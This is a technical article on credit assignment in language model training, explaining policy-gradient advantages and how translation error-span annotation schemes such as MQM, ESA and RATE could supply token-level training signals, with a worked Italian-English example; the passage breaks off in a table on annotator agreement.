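# Locating the Tokens a Critique Objects To: Error Spans and Credit Assignment in Language Model Training

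## Why a verdict on a whole text is a poor guide to its words

A large language model writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. People usually judge the finished text, such as a translation or a program, by giving it a mark or saying in a sentence or two what is wrong with it. Training the model on that judgement requires turning it into changes at individual tokens, but it is often unclear which tokens the judgement concerns. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts, call this the problem of credit assignment. Translation researchers have separately worked on a related problem for years, asking annotators, and more recently programs, to mark the exact words of a translation that are wrong.

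### How a training step changes a token

At each step, the model takes the prompt and the text it has written so far, and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text. After "I don't speak", a translation model might give "Italian" a probability of 0.6 and "Spanish" 0.3, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. Lambert's *Lecture 3* matches each part of this process to a reinforcement learning term. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the policy is the rule that leads from state to action, which here is the model in training.

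A training step slightly changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that policy gradient methods calculate this change by taking the direction that would make a given token more likely in its context and multiplying it by a number for how good the result was. A positive number makes the token more likely, a negative number makes it less likely, and zero has no effect. When the number measures how much better the result was than expected, it is called the advantage. A negative advantage on "Spanish" lowers that word's probability, and other words gain because the probabilities must sum to one, but the penalty itself does not direct that gain to "Italian".

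For a prompt $x$ and an output of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, $J$ is its average score, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before position $t$, and $A_t$ is the advantage of token $t$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the model's own outputs. The formula sums over tokens because the probability of an output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

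So the equation has a separate place, $A_t$, for a judgement on every token. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, point out the mismatch: there are $T$ places to fill and typically one score, $R(x, y)$, to fill them with. The common solution is to subtract a baseline $b$, some estimate of the score to be expected, and copy the result into every place:

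$$A_t = R(x, y) - b \quad \text{for every } t$$

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which many developers use to train reasoning models, does this with a group of outputs for the same prompt and uses the group's average score as the baseline.

### Five tokens, one score

WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, runs shared tasks, which are competitions on common data. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its task with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano.", which means "We don't speak Italian." The translation being judged is "I don't speak Spanish!", and its score is 25%.

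Two words are clearly wrong. "Spanish" should be "Italian", and "I" should be "We". Italian usually drops the pronoun and marks "we" with the verb ending *-iamo*, which a careless translator can miss. The translation also adds an exclamation mark, though few readers would mind. "Don't" and "speak" are fine.

Suppose the model produces four translations of the sentence during training, and this one scores 25 while the others score 80, 80 and 95. The average is 70, so this translation's advantage is −45. If each of its four words and the exclamation mark is one token (a real system might split "don't" in two), all five tokens get −45. The training step then makes "speak" less likely after "I don't" with the same weight that it applies to "Spanish" after "I don't speak".

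Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is less blunt. It trains a second network alongside the policy to predict, from each point in the text, the output's final score, and Lambert describes how those predictions give each token its own advantage. But the second network learns from the same final scores, so it needs many examples to learn that "Spanish" was where things went wrong. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, calls such a network notoriously difficult to train well. That is one reason methods without one, such as GRPO, caught on.

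### Right on average, and noisy

Penalizing "speak" for the error in "Spanish" can be defended because "speak" also appears in good translations, where it is rewarded for the quality of other words. Over enough samples, the undeserved penalties and rewards cancel out.

A toy example shows this cancelling. Suppose the model makes two independent choices, each at even odds. It writes "don't" or "do not", which are equally good, and "Spanish" or "Italian", of which "Italian" is better. An output with "Italian" has an advantage of +20, and one with "Spanish" has an advantage of −20. The model computes each word's probability from a raw number. At even odds, the policy gradient pushes a word's raw number by half the advantage if the model chose that word, and by minus half the advantage if it chose the alternative. When the model writes "Spanish", the push on "Spanish" is half of −20, or −10.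 When it writes "Italian", the push on "Spanish" is minus half of +20, which is also −10, so every sample pushes "Spanish" down by the same amount. When the model writes "don't", the push on "don't" is −10 if the output also contains "Spanish" and +10 if it contains "Italian". These are equally likely, so the average push is zero.

Lambert gives the general form. The average update at a position is the covariance between the advantage and the gradient of the token's log-probability, that is, the extent to which the two vary together. If the choice of token has no bearing on the score, the covariance is zero and the token stays where it is in the long run. The baseline drops out of the average too, provided it does not depend on the token chosen. (A group average that includes the output under judgement breaks this condition slightly, but only shrinks the update by a constant factor.)

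The pushes on "don't" cancel out only over many samples. Brunskill (2026), in *Lecture 6* of a Stanford course, describes the basic estimate as "Unbiased but very noisy". In the toy case, a single sample moves "don't" as much as it moves "Spanish". With four samples, the pushes on "don't" fail to cancel five times out of eight, and the typical leftover is 5, half the size of the real signal on "Spanish". With a hundred samples, the typical leftover falls to about 1.

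And the toy sentence has only one other choice to make noise. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) makes the effect of length visible with a simple piece of bookkeeping. Imagine that the advantage of the output is a sum of hidden contributions, $a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_T$, one from each token. The update for token $t$ then splits in two:

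$$A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_t = a_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_t + \Big(\sum_{s \neq t} a_s\Big) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_t$$

The part with $a_t$ is the token's own credit or blame. The rest is credit or blame for all the other tokens, applied to this one. For "speak" in the running example, $a_t$ is about zero, and nearly the whole update comes from "I" and "Spanish". Each update includes credit or blame for four other tokens in a five-token sentence, and for 499 others in a page of 500 tokens.

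Zhang estimates that the variance of the whole gradient is roughly the number of actions times the variance of the score, so a text ten times as long gives a gradient with ten times the variance. *BoostAPR* (2026), a paper on training models to repair programs, finds the same linear growth and calculates how much the variance would fall if training could identify exactly which tokens matter. If only $k$ of the $T$ tokens matter and the training applies the reward to those alone, the variance falls by a factor of $T/k$. For a 100-token patch with 20 tokens of real edits, that is a factor of five. By the same formula, the variance falls by a factor of 2.5 for the Italian sentence, which has two wrong tokens out of five, and would fall by a factor of 250 for a 500-token document with the same two mistakes.

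These factors are best read as orders of magnitude, because the linear rate depends on how the updates at different tokens relate to one another, and neighbouring tokens in real text are hardly independent. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) makes the weaker assumption that correlations between positions are not negative, and concludes only that the expected squared size of the gradient grows with length. Many training programs also divide each output's total by its length. In Lambert's example, this gives each token of a four-token output a weight of 0.25 and each token of a seven-token output a weight of 0.14. The division stops long texts from dominating the training step, but it shrinks the signal along with the noise, so "speak" is no better separated from "Spanish".

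Actual outputs are far longer than a sentence. Zhang gives about 500 tokens for a school-level mathematics problem, an average of about 23,000 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on competition problems, and about 131,000 for software agents in one reported set-up. Equal blame can still work at such lengths, since DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason under GRPO, with the same advantage on every token of an answer. Zhang attributes this to answers containing few critical decisions, which keeps the signal manageable. That is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic of *BoostAPR*, in which equal blame is wasteful precisely when only a few tokens among thousands are decisive. A likelier reason, or at least an additional one, is that developers can use an enormous number of samples when a program checks the answers for free. When a careful reader, human or machine, has to judge each answer, samples are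 more expensive and the waste matters more.

### What a critique adds, and what it leaves open

A critique is a judgement in words of a whole output, and it may or may not say where the fault lies. A careful reader might say of the translation "I don't speak Spanish!" that it names the wrong language and changes who is speaking. This narrows down the fault much more than a score of 25%, which would fit many different faults. The critique comes close to saying where the fault lies, but it doesn't quote any words from the translation.

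The address is a span, a continuous stretch of the output given by its start and end. If we count characters from zero and set the end at the first character after the stretch, "I" is the span from 0 to 1 and "Spanish" is the span from 14 to 21. An error span is a span that someone has marked as wrong. Annotators usually also record other details, such as how serious the error is, following protocols that translation researchers have refined over years.

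Zhang defines a token's credit as the average difference in score between continuing the text with the token the model wrote and continuing it with a replacement drawn from a stated set of alternatives, with everything else about the procedure kept the same. Replacing the mistaken "Spanish" with "Italian" should raise the score sharply, but replacing "speak" with "talk" should not. Measuring credit directly takes a lot of computation because it requires generating and scoring many continuations from every position in the text. A critic who points at "Spanish" offers a substitute that takes much less computation. Zhang is right to insist that it is a substitute, because a word can look wrong without making the output worse, and an early word that looks fine can commit the model to a bad ending.

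Locating an error, explaining it and correcting it are also separate tasks. For the Italian sentence, the location is 14 to 21, the explanation is that the translation names the wrong language, and the correction is "We don't speak Italian." The location alone doesn't show whether "Spanish" is the wrong language or merely out of place. The correction shows the location only if the corrector changed as little as possible. "Italian isn't a language we know" is also a tolerable translation, but a word-by-word comparison with it would mark the entire original translation as wrong. WMT (2025) had separate tasks for scoring a translation, finding the error spans and their severity, and correcting the text. For the correction task, it encouraged entrants to use explanations written by language models. WMT (2026) listed error span detection as its first task and had no correction task.

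To use the critique in training, then, someone has to do three things. The critique must come apart into separate objections, here one about the language and one about the speaker. Each objection needs its span. "Names the wrong language" leads to "Spanish" easily enough, since only one word in the translation names a language. "Changes who is speaking" leads to "I", but only for a reader who looks back at the Italian and sees the plural in *parliamo*. Finally the spans have to become numbers in the training step. The simplest way is to give each token a weight $w_t$, one inside a marked span and zero outside, and to multiply:

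$$A_t = w_t \,\big(R(x, y) - b\big)$$

| Token | Objection | Advantage from the score alone | Advantage with the spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | changes who is speaking | −45 | −45 |
| don't | none | −45 | 0 |
| speak | none | −45 | 0 |
| Spanish | names the wrong language | −45 | −45 |
| ! | none | −45 | 0 |

The right-hand column is what a perfect reader would produce. It removes the noise on "don't" and "speak", but marking spans carries a risk that equal blame does not. The chance errors in the middle column cancel over many samples. If whoever finds the spans regularly marks "speak" when "Spanish" is at fault, the error is in the same direction every time, and training on more samples only reinforces it.

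## How translators mark errors: spans, categories and severities

Translation researchers get marks on individual words in two ways. They can have someone correct the translation and use a program to find which words changed, or they can ask a reader to highlight what is wrong. The results often look alike, even though the corrector decides how to fix the translation and the reader decides which words are wrong.

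### Tags from a correction

Word-level quality estimation is the task of predicting which words of a translation are wrong without seeing a reference translation. Its first labels came from post-editing, in which a translator corrects the machine's output. The organisers of WMT's *Shared Task* on quality estimation then compared the output with its correction using TER, a program that lines up two texts with as few edits as possible. Under the rule given in *MLQE-PE* (2020), a dataset of post-edited translations, a word is tagged OK if it has a counterpart in the correction and BAD if the editor deleted or replaced it.

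An editor corrects "I don't speak Spanish!" to "We don't speak Italian." The tokens "I", "Spanish" and "!" get the tag BAD because the editor replaced them, while "don't" and "speak" get OK. With only two tags, the scheme cannot record that the wrong punctuation matters less than the wrong language.

Early tags covered only the words in the translation. WMT later added a tag for each gap between words, as well as one before the first word and one after the last, so a sentence of N tokens has 2N + 1 tags, or 11 for the five tokens here. A gap is tagged BAD if the editor inserted anything in it.

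Once a translation has been corrected, the rule can produce the tags without further human annotation. *IndicQE-APE* (2026), a benchmark for Indian languages, applied the rule to 40,685 segments (sentences or short passages) that had no released tags. On segments that already had tags, the rule reproduced them almost exactly, with a Matthews correlation of 0.963 over about 634,000 tokens, where 1 is perfect agreement.

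But the rule tags every word an editor changed, and an editor sometimes has to change a word that was right. Suppose the translation had been "He doesn't speak Spanish." The correction replaces "He" and "Spanish", and changing "He" to "We" means "doesn't" has to become "don't", so the rule tags all three words BAD. A reader would mark only "He" and "Spanish", since "doesn't" is the right form after "He". Training that penalized every BAD word would push the model away from correct grammar.

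Editors also make unnecessary changes. *Correct Me If You Can* (2020), which compares corrections with highlighted errors for training translation models, reports that editors rewrote translations that were already adequate and fluent. People who could only highlight errors intervened unnecessarily less often because they had less freedom. *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (2021) compared tags derived from corrections with explicitly marked errors on the same translations from Romanian and Estonian into English, and found that the tags labelled a considerably higher share of words as wrong.

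The amount of editing also doesn't show how much harm an error does. Deleting "don't" from "We don't speak Italian" reverses its meaning, but an editor can repair it with one word. In *MLQE-PE*, raters gave low scores to some translations that needed little editing and high scores to others that editors changed a great deal. Scores and the amount of editing agree on average, but that doesn't help much in judging a particular word.

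The BAD tag is rather coarse even for its original purpose, helping post-editors. In *Extending Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Assistance*, Wei, Utsuro and Nagata (2022) proposed finer tags that indicate the edit a word needs.

### MQM: a span, a category and a severity

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a catalogue of error types from which each user picks a suitable set. It came out of two European Union projects that ran from 2012 to 2018. WMT's version follows *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), in which professional translators read each segment in the context of its document, highlighted every error, and gave it a category and a severity.

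The main error categories are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and locale convention, such as date and currency formats. Each has subcategories. Accuracy includes mistranslation, addition and omission, and fluency includes grammar, punctuation and register. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader because it significantly changes the meaning or appears in a prominent place. Readers would notice a minor error, but it wouldn't mislead them. Annotators can also mark a personal preference as neutral.

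A major error adds 5 points to the penalty and a minor one adds 1, with two exceptions. A minor punctuation error adds only 0.1, since such errors rarely affect meaning and a program can easily fix them. A segment too garbled for anyone to pick out separate errors counts as a non-translation and adds 25. Neutral marks add nothing.

The MQM standard suggested 10 points for a major error. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking of translation systems with the ability to tell them apart. They had no reason to consider how much more a training step should penalize a major error than a minor one.

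In the running example, "Spanish" is a major mistranslation and adds 5 points to the penalty. "I" is probably another, since it misleads the reader about who is speaking. The exclamation mark is harder to classify. It adds nothing if the annotator considers it a matter of taste, 0.1 as a minor punctuation error, and 1 as a style error if the annotator feels that it makes a flat statement sound indignant. The total is therefore 10, 10.1 or 11. The decision about "I" matters far more, because if the speaker is a spokesman for whom "I" and "we" are nearly interchangeable, the error is minor and the total falls by 4.

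WMT (2025) subtracts the same points from zero, so the middle reading gives −10.1. It sets no lower limit, so a segment with six major errors gets −30, lower than the fixed −25 for an untranslated segment. Freitag and colleagues avoided this by letting annotators mark at most five errors per segment.

### ESA and RATE

*Error Span Annotation* (ESA; Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) removed the categories. Annotators highlight each error as minor or major, then score the whole segment on a slider from 0 to 100. They did not need MQM training, and the median annotator took 34 seconds per segment, against 49 seconds with MQM.

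They use the slider for the official score because adding up points works badly on texts of different lengths. Repeating a segment that has two major errors doubles its penalty, although the translation is no worse. They also used the slider to check the MQM weights. The marked errors best tracked the slider when a major error counted 4.8 times as much as a minor one, so MQM's ratio of 5 to 1 is a decent description of how much more major errors bother annotators.

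However, a sensible ratio can still produce an unreasonable total. WMT (2026) converts a system's predicted spans into a score by starting at 100 and subtracting 10 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. With two major errors and a doubtful minor one, the running example scores 77.5. The 25% that Lavie and colleagues gave it seems closer to a reader's judgement, since the ESA slider has "some meaning preserved" at 33%. Two major errors ruin a sentence this short, but they might not ruin a paragraph.

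Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, think MQM has too many categories and both protocols have too few severities. They count 36 subcategories in MQM's core version and about 200 in the full one, some hard to tell apart. Their protocol, RATE, has ten categories plus "other". Four concern meaning: mistranslation, undertranslation, overtranslation and omission. The remaining six are grammar, fluency, style, inconsistency, names, and text that should have stayed untranslated. They dropped terminology as a category because a wrong term either distorts the meaning, and so is a mistranslation, or fits another category.

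RATE severities run from 5, for critical errors, down to 1, for points that some translators wouldn't call errors. Annotators also give separate scores for accuracy and fluency. Thirteen professional translators applied the protocol to English–Russian translations and marked an average of 4.66 errors per segment. About 27% of those errors had severity 3, the middle of the scale, which a two-level scheme would force annotators to round up or down.

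To compare RATE with MQM, RATE's designers count severities 4 and 5 as major and 2 and 3 as minor. They leave out severity 1 because standard MQM has no equivalent, according to *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026). MQM's neutral mark comes close, but it also carries no penalty.

The running example might look like this under the four schemes:

| Token | OK/BAD | MQM | ESA | RATE |
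|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | BAD | mistranslation, major: 5 | major | mistranslation, 4 |
| don't | OK | no mark | no mark | no mark |
| speak | OK | no mark | no mark | no mark |
| Spanish | BAD | mistranslation, major: 5 | major | mistranslation, 5 |
| ! | BAD | punctuation, minor: 0.1 | minor or no mark | grammar, 1 |
| Whole segment | no score | 10.1 points off | 25% | 10 points off |

### Where an error is

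Translators usually divide errors into accuracy errors, which concern how the translation relates to the source, and fluency errors, which a reader can judge from the translation alone. For training, a more useful distinction is whether the error occurs at a specific place in the output.

Wrong words and additions can be highlighted in the translation. If it says "Spanish" where it should say "Italian", the whole word is wrong. If it says "We don't speak Italian or French" and the source doesn't mention French, the error is "or French". A highlight can also include words that aren't wrong. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024) discuss a highlight over "a story about" where the translation needed "an example of", and point out that there is no particular reason for the model to avoid "a" or "about" in those positions.

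Agreement errors are harder to locate because they involve two words that do not fit together. In *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*, Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena (2018) added categories for gender, number, case and person to MQM to suit Croatian. In one example, "The cats walk" becomes "Mačka hodaju", roughly "The cat walk". Each word is correct Croatian on its own, and either could be the mistake until the plural in the English source shows that it is the noun. Klubička et al. also separated agreement within a phrase from agreement across a sentence, where the two words can have a lot of correct text between them.

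When an error involves two separated words, ESA annotators tend to mark both. Kocmi and colleagues give the example of "I've entered the burrata dimension" translated as "ich habe die Burrata-Dimension eingegeben", where *eingegeben* means "entered" as in typing something in. They would correct it to *eingetreten*, which needs *bin* instead of *habe*, so the annotator marked *habe* as well. But German has another verb for entering a place, *betreten*, which takes *habe*, and with that correction only the last word is wrong. The mark on *habe* therefore depends on the correction the annotator had in mind. OK/BAD tags have the same problem, but here it occurs even though people mark the errors directly.

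In RATE, annotators can link two spans with a shared number. This is useful for marking inconsistency, as when a Russian text about squash uses the word for pumpkin in one place and the word for courgette in another, though either word might be acceptable alone. Inconsistency was rare in the English–Russian data, at 0.07 errors per segment, but it had the highest average severity of any category, 4.50.

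A word-order error covers a region of text in which no single word is obviously the wrong one. In "We don't Italian speak", either "Italian" came too early or "speak" came too late. WMT turned off TER's option to recognize moved words, so a move counts as a deletion and an insertion. An aligner can then delete "Italian" and insert it after "speak", delete "speak" and insert it before "Italian", or replace each word with the other. Each repair takes two edits, but the resulting tags differ. For a model that writes from left to right, the best candidate for the wrong token is "Italian", the first to depart from normal English order. The annotators in *Correct Me If You Can* had no way to mark word-order errors.

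A tone error can be confined to one word. Klubička and colleagues mention a Croatian translation that calls the first woman in space *ženska* instead of *žena*, roughly "broad" instead of "woman". A tone error can also affect a whole text, as when a translator addresses a customer informally and uses informal pronouns throughout. Some stiffness has no location that annotators can agree to mark. The ESA tutorial includes a German sentence that is correct but unnatural, for which annotators should highlight nothing and set the slider to about 70%. Training on the spans alone would treat that sentence as perfect.

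Such cases are common. In the English–Russian data, fluency, RATE's category for awkward phrasing and unnatural constructions, accounts for 1.96 of the 4.66 errors per segment, compared with 1.16 for mistranslation. Fluency errors have the vaguest boundaries, but they are also less severe on average, at 2.80 compared with 3.99 for mistranslation.

When a translation is wrong everywhere, MQM uses a single non-translation mark over the entire segment. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) includes a similar instruction in its ESA prompt for language models, which is to mark all of the output and give it 0 if it is in the wrong language. A span that covers everything gives no more information about particular tokens than the score does.

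### Words that are missing

If a model translates "Non parliamo bene l'italiano" ("We don't speak Italian well") as "We don't speak Italian", the translation omits *bene* and loses much of the meaning, but a reader looking for a wrong word in the English won't find one.

The error can still be traced to a definite point, where the model wrote a full stop after "Italian" instead of "well". In that sense the full stop is the token at fault, although it is correct punctuation and the repaired sentence needs it one position later. Penalizing it would not steer the model towards "well" in particular.

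Another translator might have written "We don't speak good Italian." That puts the gap before "Italian" and makes "Italian" the suspect token. The missing idea is the same in both cases, but the token to blame depends on the correction someone has in mind.

Older quality estimation handled omissions with the gap tags. WMT gave a gap one BAD tag however many words were missing, and also tagged the untranslated source words, here *bene*. This records the position and the lost content, but it requires a corrected translation first and doesn't record severity. It can also flag harmless cuts if the editor restores them. In an example from Popov and colleagues, an English passage repeats "gene-environment interaction" in consecutive sentences, and the Russian version leaves out the repetition. They instruct annotators not to count this as an error.

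When WMT switched to marking errors as spans of characters, annotators needed a character to mark for each omission. Zerva, Blain and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Quality Estimation Shared Task at WMT 2024*, allowed annotations on a single white space. Annotators can then mark a missing "good" on the space before "Italian", but they can't do the same for a missing "well", because there is no space between "Italian" and the full stop. Many language models also use tokens that include the space before a word, so converting a mark on the space to tokens would put it on "Italian".

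A zero-length span would avoid both problems. Its start and end would be the same, 22 and 22 for the missing "well", so it would mark the gap without including any token. But for 2026, WMT requires a span's end to be greater than its start, which rules out zero-length spans. Its evaluation compares spans by the share of characters they have in common, and a zero-length span contains no characters.

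For each segment, systems in the 2026 task instead mark a separate omission field "minor" or "major", or leave it empty. ESA annotators do much the same by clicking a [MISSING] marker after the text. Kocmi and colleagues preferred the marker to highlights in the source because they wanted a protocol that would also work when the source is audio or video. MQM and RATE let annotators highlight the omitted words in the source. This records what was omitted, but someone else has to decide where the translation should have expressed it.

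| Method | Shows the position in the translation | Shows what is missing | Gives a severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap tag | yes | yes, with source tags | no |
| Marked white space | only where there is a space | no | yes |
| Zero-length span | yes | no | could |
| [MISSING] marker or omission field | no | no | yes |
| Highlight in the source | no | yes | yes |

The omission marker is good enough for scoring a translation, and annotators weigh omissions heavily. Across the segments that Kocmi and colleagues studied, the number of omissions had a correlation of −0.45 with the slider score, nearly as strong as the −0.52 for major errors and much stronger than the −0.20 for minor ones. The marker is the least helpful method for training, because it records an error without identifying any token to penalize. With a corrected sentence, a training step can directly raise the probability of "well",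 which no mark on the original words can do.

### What training can do without

Freitag and colleagues leave the location of an error out of their scoring rule for evaluation, on the grounds that the span adds little once the severity and category are known. Training on individual tokens, however, needs the span most. It also benefits from the severity, since the MQM weights make "Spanish" count fifty times as much as the exclamation mark.

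Most error categories help diagnose a system's strengths and weaknesses. Klubička and colleagues used them to show that neural translation was especially good at agreement between distant words. This helps a developer choose between systems, but it doesn't identify any more tokens for a training step to change. Zerva and colleagues left the categories out of their error detection task, merged critical errors into major ones and ignored neutral marks. For 2026, WMT makes the category optional and doesn't use it in the score. The training method of Zhang and colleagues uses it only to give minor punctuation errors less weight, and cuts the weight of a non-translation from 25 to 5.

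A few labels are still worth keeping because they change how to read the span. "Omission" means that the highlighted character, if there is one, may not itself be wrong. A link between two spans shows that they belong to one error, which matters if training would otherwise count it twice. MQM also has a label for errors in the source text, and it would make little sense to penalize a model for translating those faithfully.

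Some annotation rules that made sense only for scoring also carry over to training. Freitag and colleagues told annotators to stop at the five worst errors in a segment, and to mark only the most severe error where several overlapped. Kocmi and colleagues accepted a highlight over the rough area of an error. These shortcuts do little harm to a ranking of translation systems. In training, however, an unmarked sixth error counts as good text, and a loose highlight around "Spanish" also marks "speak" as an error.

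## How far people agree on where an error is

Two translators who mark errors in the same text rarely produce the same marks. They may disagree on whether there is an error, as when only one objects to the exclamation mark in "I don't speak Spanish!". They may agree that "We don't Italian speak" has a word-order error, but one marks "Italian" and the other "speak". They may place an error on the same word but highlight different spans, one choosing "Spanish" and the other "speak Spanish". Even when they highlight the same characters, they may choose different categories or severities.

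Only some of these differences matter for scoring a translation. Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza point out in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (2026) that an annotator who misses one major error and marks a correct word instead gets the same MQM total as a colleague who marked the right one. In training, the same mistake penalizes the wrong token. An agreement figure is therefore hard to use unless you know which differences it counts.

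### Kappa, alpha and F1

The obvious measure is the share of decisions on which two annotators agree, but most words in a decent translation are right, and people agree about those without trying. Suppose two annotators each mark 10 tokens out of 100 and have 5 of them in common. They agree on 90 tokens, the 5 that both marked and the 85 that neither did. Had each marked 10 tokens at random, they would still agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa takes that chance level, $p_e$, as zero and perfect agreement as one, and places the observed agreement, $p_o$, between them:

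$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. It divides the observed disagreement, $D_o$, by the disagreement $D_e$ that would result from shuffling all the annotators' labels, and subtracts the ratio from one:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For the 100 tokens, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa, but alpha has the advantage that it works with any number of annotators and can treat a large difference as worse than a small one. Suppose one annotator gives three translations penalties of 0, 5 and 10, and another gives them 0, 10 and 5. The squared differences are 0, 25 and 25, which average 16.7. Across all fifteen pairs of the six penalties, the average squared difference is 40, so alpha is 1 − 16.7/40, or 0.58. Researchers often want an alpha of at least 0.667 before they draw even tentative conclusions,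 although *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* suggests that this may be unrealistic for such a subjective task.

F1 ignores the words that neither annotator marked. It treats one person's marks as the truth and combines the other's precision and recall. Swapping the two people swaps precision with recall and leaves F1 unchanged, so it doesn't matter whose marks play the truth. At the level of characters, suppose the first annotator marks "I" and "Spanish", which is 8 characters, and the second marks "speak Spanish", which is 13 with the space. They share the 7 characters of "Spanish". Precision is 7/13, recall is 7/8, and

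$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 7}{13 + 8} \approx 0.67$$

WMT's version gives half credit for characters that both annotators marked but with different severities. If the first annotator called the error major and the second called it minor, the 7 shared characters would count as 3.5 and F1 would drop to 0.33.

### When two marks count as the same error

Two sets of marks can be compared by counting characters or by counting matching pairs of marks. Counting pairs requires a rule for when two marks match, and Perrella and colleagues compare three such rules. The exact-match rule requires the same start and end, while the any-overlap rule requires only one shared character. The rule they recommend, "match with partial overlap and partial credit" (MPP), also pairs marks that share a character, but the credit depends on how much the marks overlap.

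For a pair consisting of a mark $\hat s$ by the second annotator and a mark $s$ by the first, MPP divides the number of shared characters by the length of $\hat s$ to get precision, and by the length of $s$ to get recall. It then averages over all the marks each person made, with zero for any mark left without a partner:

$$P = \frac{1}{|\hat S|}\sum_{(\hat s, s) \in M} \frac{|\hat s \cap s|}{|\hat s|} \qquad R = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(\hat s, s) \in M} \frac{|\hat s \cap s|}{|s|}$$

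$\hat S$ and $S$ are the two sets of marks, and $M$ is the set of pairs, in which no mark appears twice. MPP uses the pairing with the highest F1.

The table gives the F1 of four possible second annotators, when the first has marked "I" and "Spanish":

| Second annotator's marks | Exact match | Any overlap | MPP | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "speak Spanish" | 0 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| "I don't" and "speak Spanish!" | 0 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
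| "Spanish" | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| "I" | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.22 |

When any overlap counts as a match, longer marks tend to score better because they are more likely to touch one of the other person's marks. The annotator who marked "I don't" and "speak Spanish!" marked every word of the sentence and gets a perfect score. Perrella and colleagues confirmed this effect by taking marks produced by language models and lengthening them on both sides, a few characters at a time. Scores for any overlap rose as the marks became less precise, while MPP declined, as it should. Exact match fell almost to zero after a few characters, which makes it too strict for people who often disagree about boundaries.

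Counting characters gives longer errors too much weight. In the last two rows, each annotator found one of two major errors, but one scores 0.93 and the other 0.22 because "Spanish" is longer than "I". MQM and ESA give every error a severity that doesn't depend on its length. MPP also keeps length from affecting an error's weight by calculating the shares within each pair first, so missing "I" lowers the score as much as missing "Spanish".

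Pairing each mark only once also penalizes a wrong error count. Someone who marked the eight wrong characters one by one would get a perfect character-level score, even though MQM would count eight major errors and take off 40 points instead of 10. But when one person marks an error in two places and another marks it in one, as with *habe* and *eingegeben* in the burrata sentence, MPP leaves a mark without a partner although both people saw the same mistake. Perrella and colleagues accept that the choice between the two measures depends on the purpose. For training, counting characters, or better still tokens, has some merit, since a false mark over ten tokens wrongly penalizes all ten.

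### What annotators agree on

Klubička and colleagues had two annotators mark errors in the same 300 Croatian translations, 100 from each of three systems. Sentence-level agreement (kappa) was 0.64 on whether a sentence contained any error and 0.51 on which kinds it contained. Among the kinds of error, agreement was highest for untranslated text (0.72), which is easy to recognize, and lower for mistranslation (0.53), word order (0.40), omission (0.37) and register (0.27). The annotators had the same training and sometimes discussed difficult sentences, so two people who trained and worked separately would probably have agreed less.

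Agreement also fell as the translations got better. When annotators judged whether there was any error, kappa was 0.80 for the weakest system and 0.51 for the neural one, which made about half as many mistakes. The mistakes that remain in a good translation tend to be debatable.

These figures don't measure whether annotators agree on where in a sentence an error is. Klubička and colleagues chose whole sentences partly because an earlier MQM project, which compared individual tokens, had reached kappas of only 0.25 to 0.34 and had found that annotators disagreed over how far an error extends. In one of their own examples, the source reads "Trakhtenberg was the presenter of many programs before Hali-Gali times", and the translation is "Bio je voditelj Trakhtenberg brojnih programa Hali-Gali prije puta", roughly "Was presenter Trakhtenberg of many programmes Hali-Gali before times". Both annotators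 recorded a word-order error but put it in different places, which a sentence-level kappa counts as full agreement. Moving either *prije* ("before") to the left or "Hali-Gali" to the right repairs the ending, which would explain why they placed the error differently.

*GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2024) recomputed agreement on WMT's English–German MQM data. For spans, alpha was 0.456 in the 2020 data and 0.501 in the 2021 data. For whole segments, kappa was 0.208 and 0.230. These are different coefficients on different units, so the higher span figures don't show that people find it easier to locate an error than to judge a segment. For their own data, Yan and colleagues trained the annotators on a first batch and had two more experts revise the marks. Agreement in that data, averaged over the eight translation tasks, was 0.574 for spans and 0.347 for segments.

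A better way to separate the kinds of disagreement is to take one set of marks and gradually demand more of a match. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* does this for two datasets, using three rounds of MQM annotation from WMT 2023 and two of ESA annotation from WMT 2025:

| What two people have to agree on | F1, MQM 2023 | F1, ESA 2025 |
|---|---|---|
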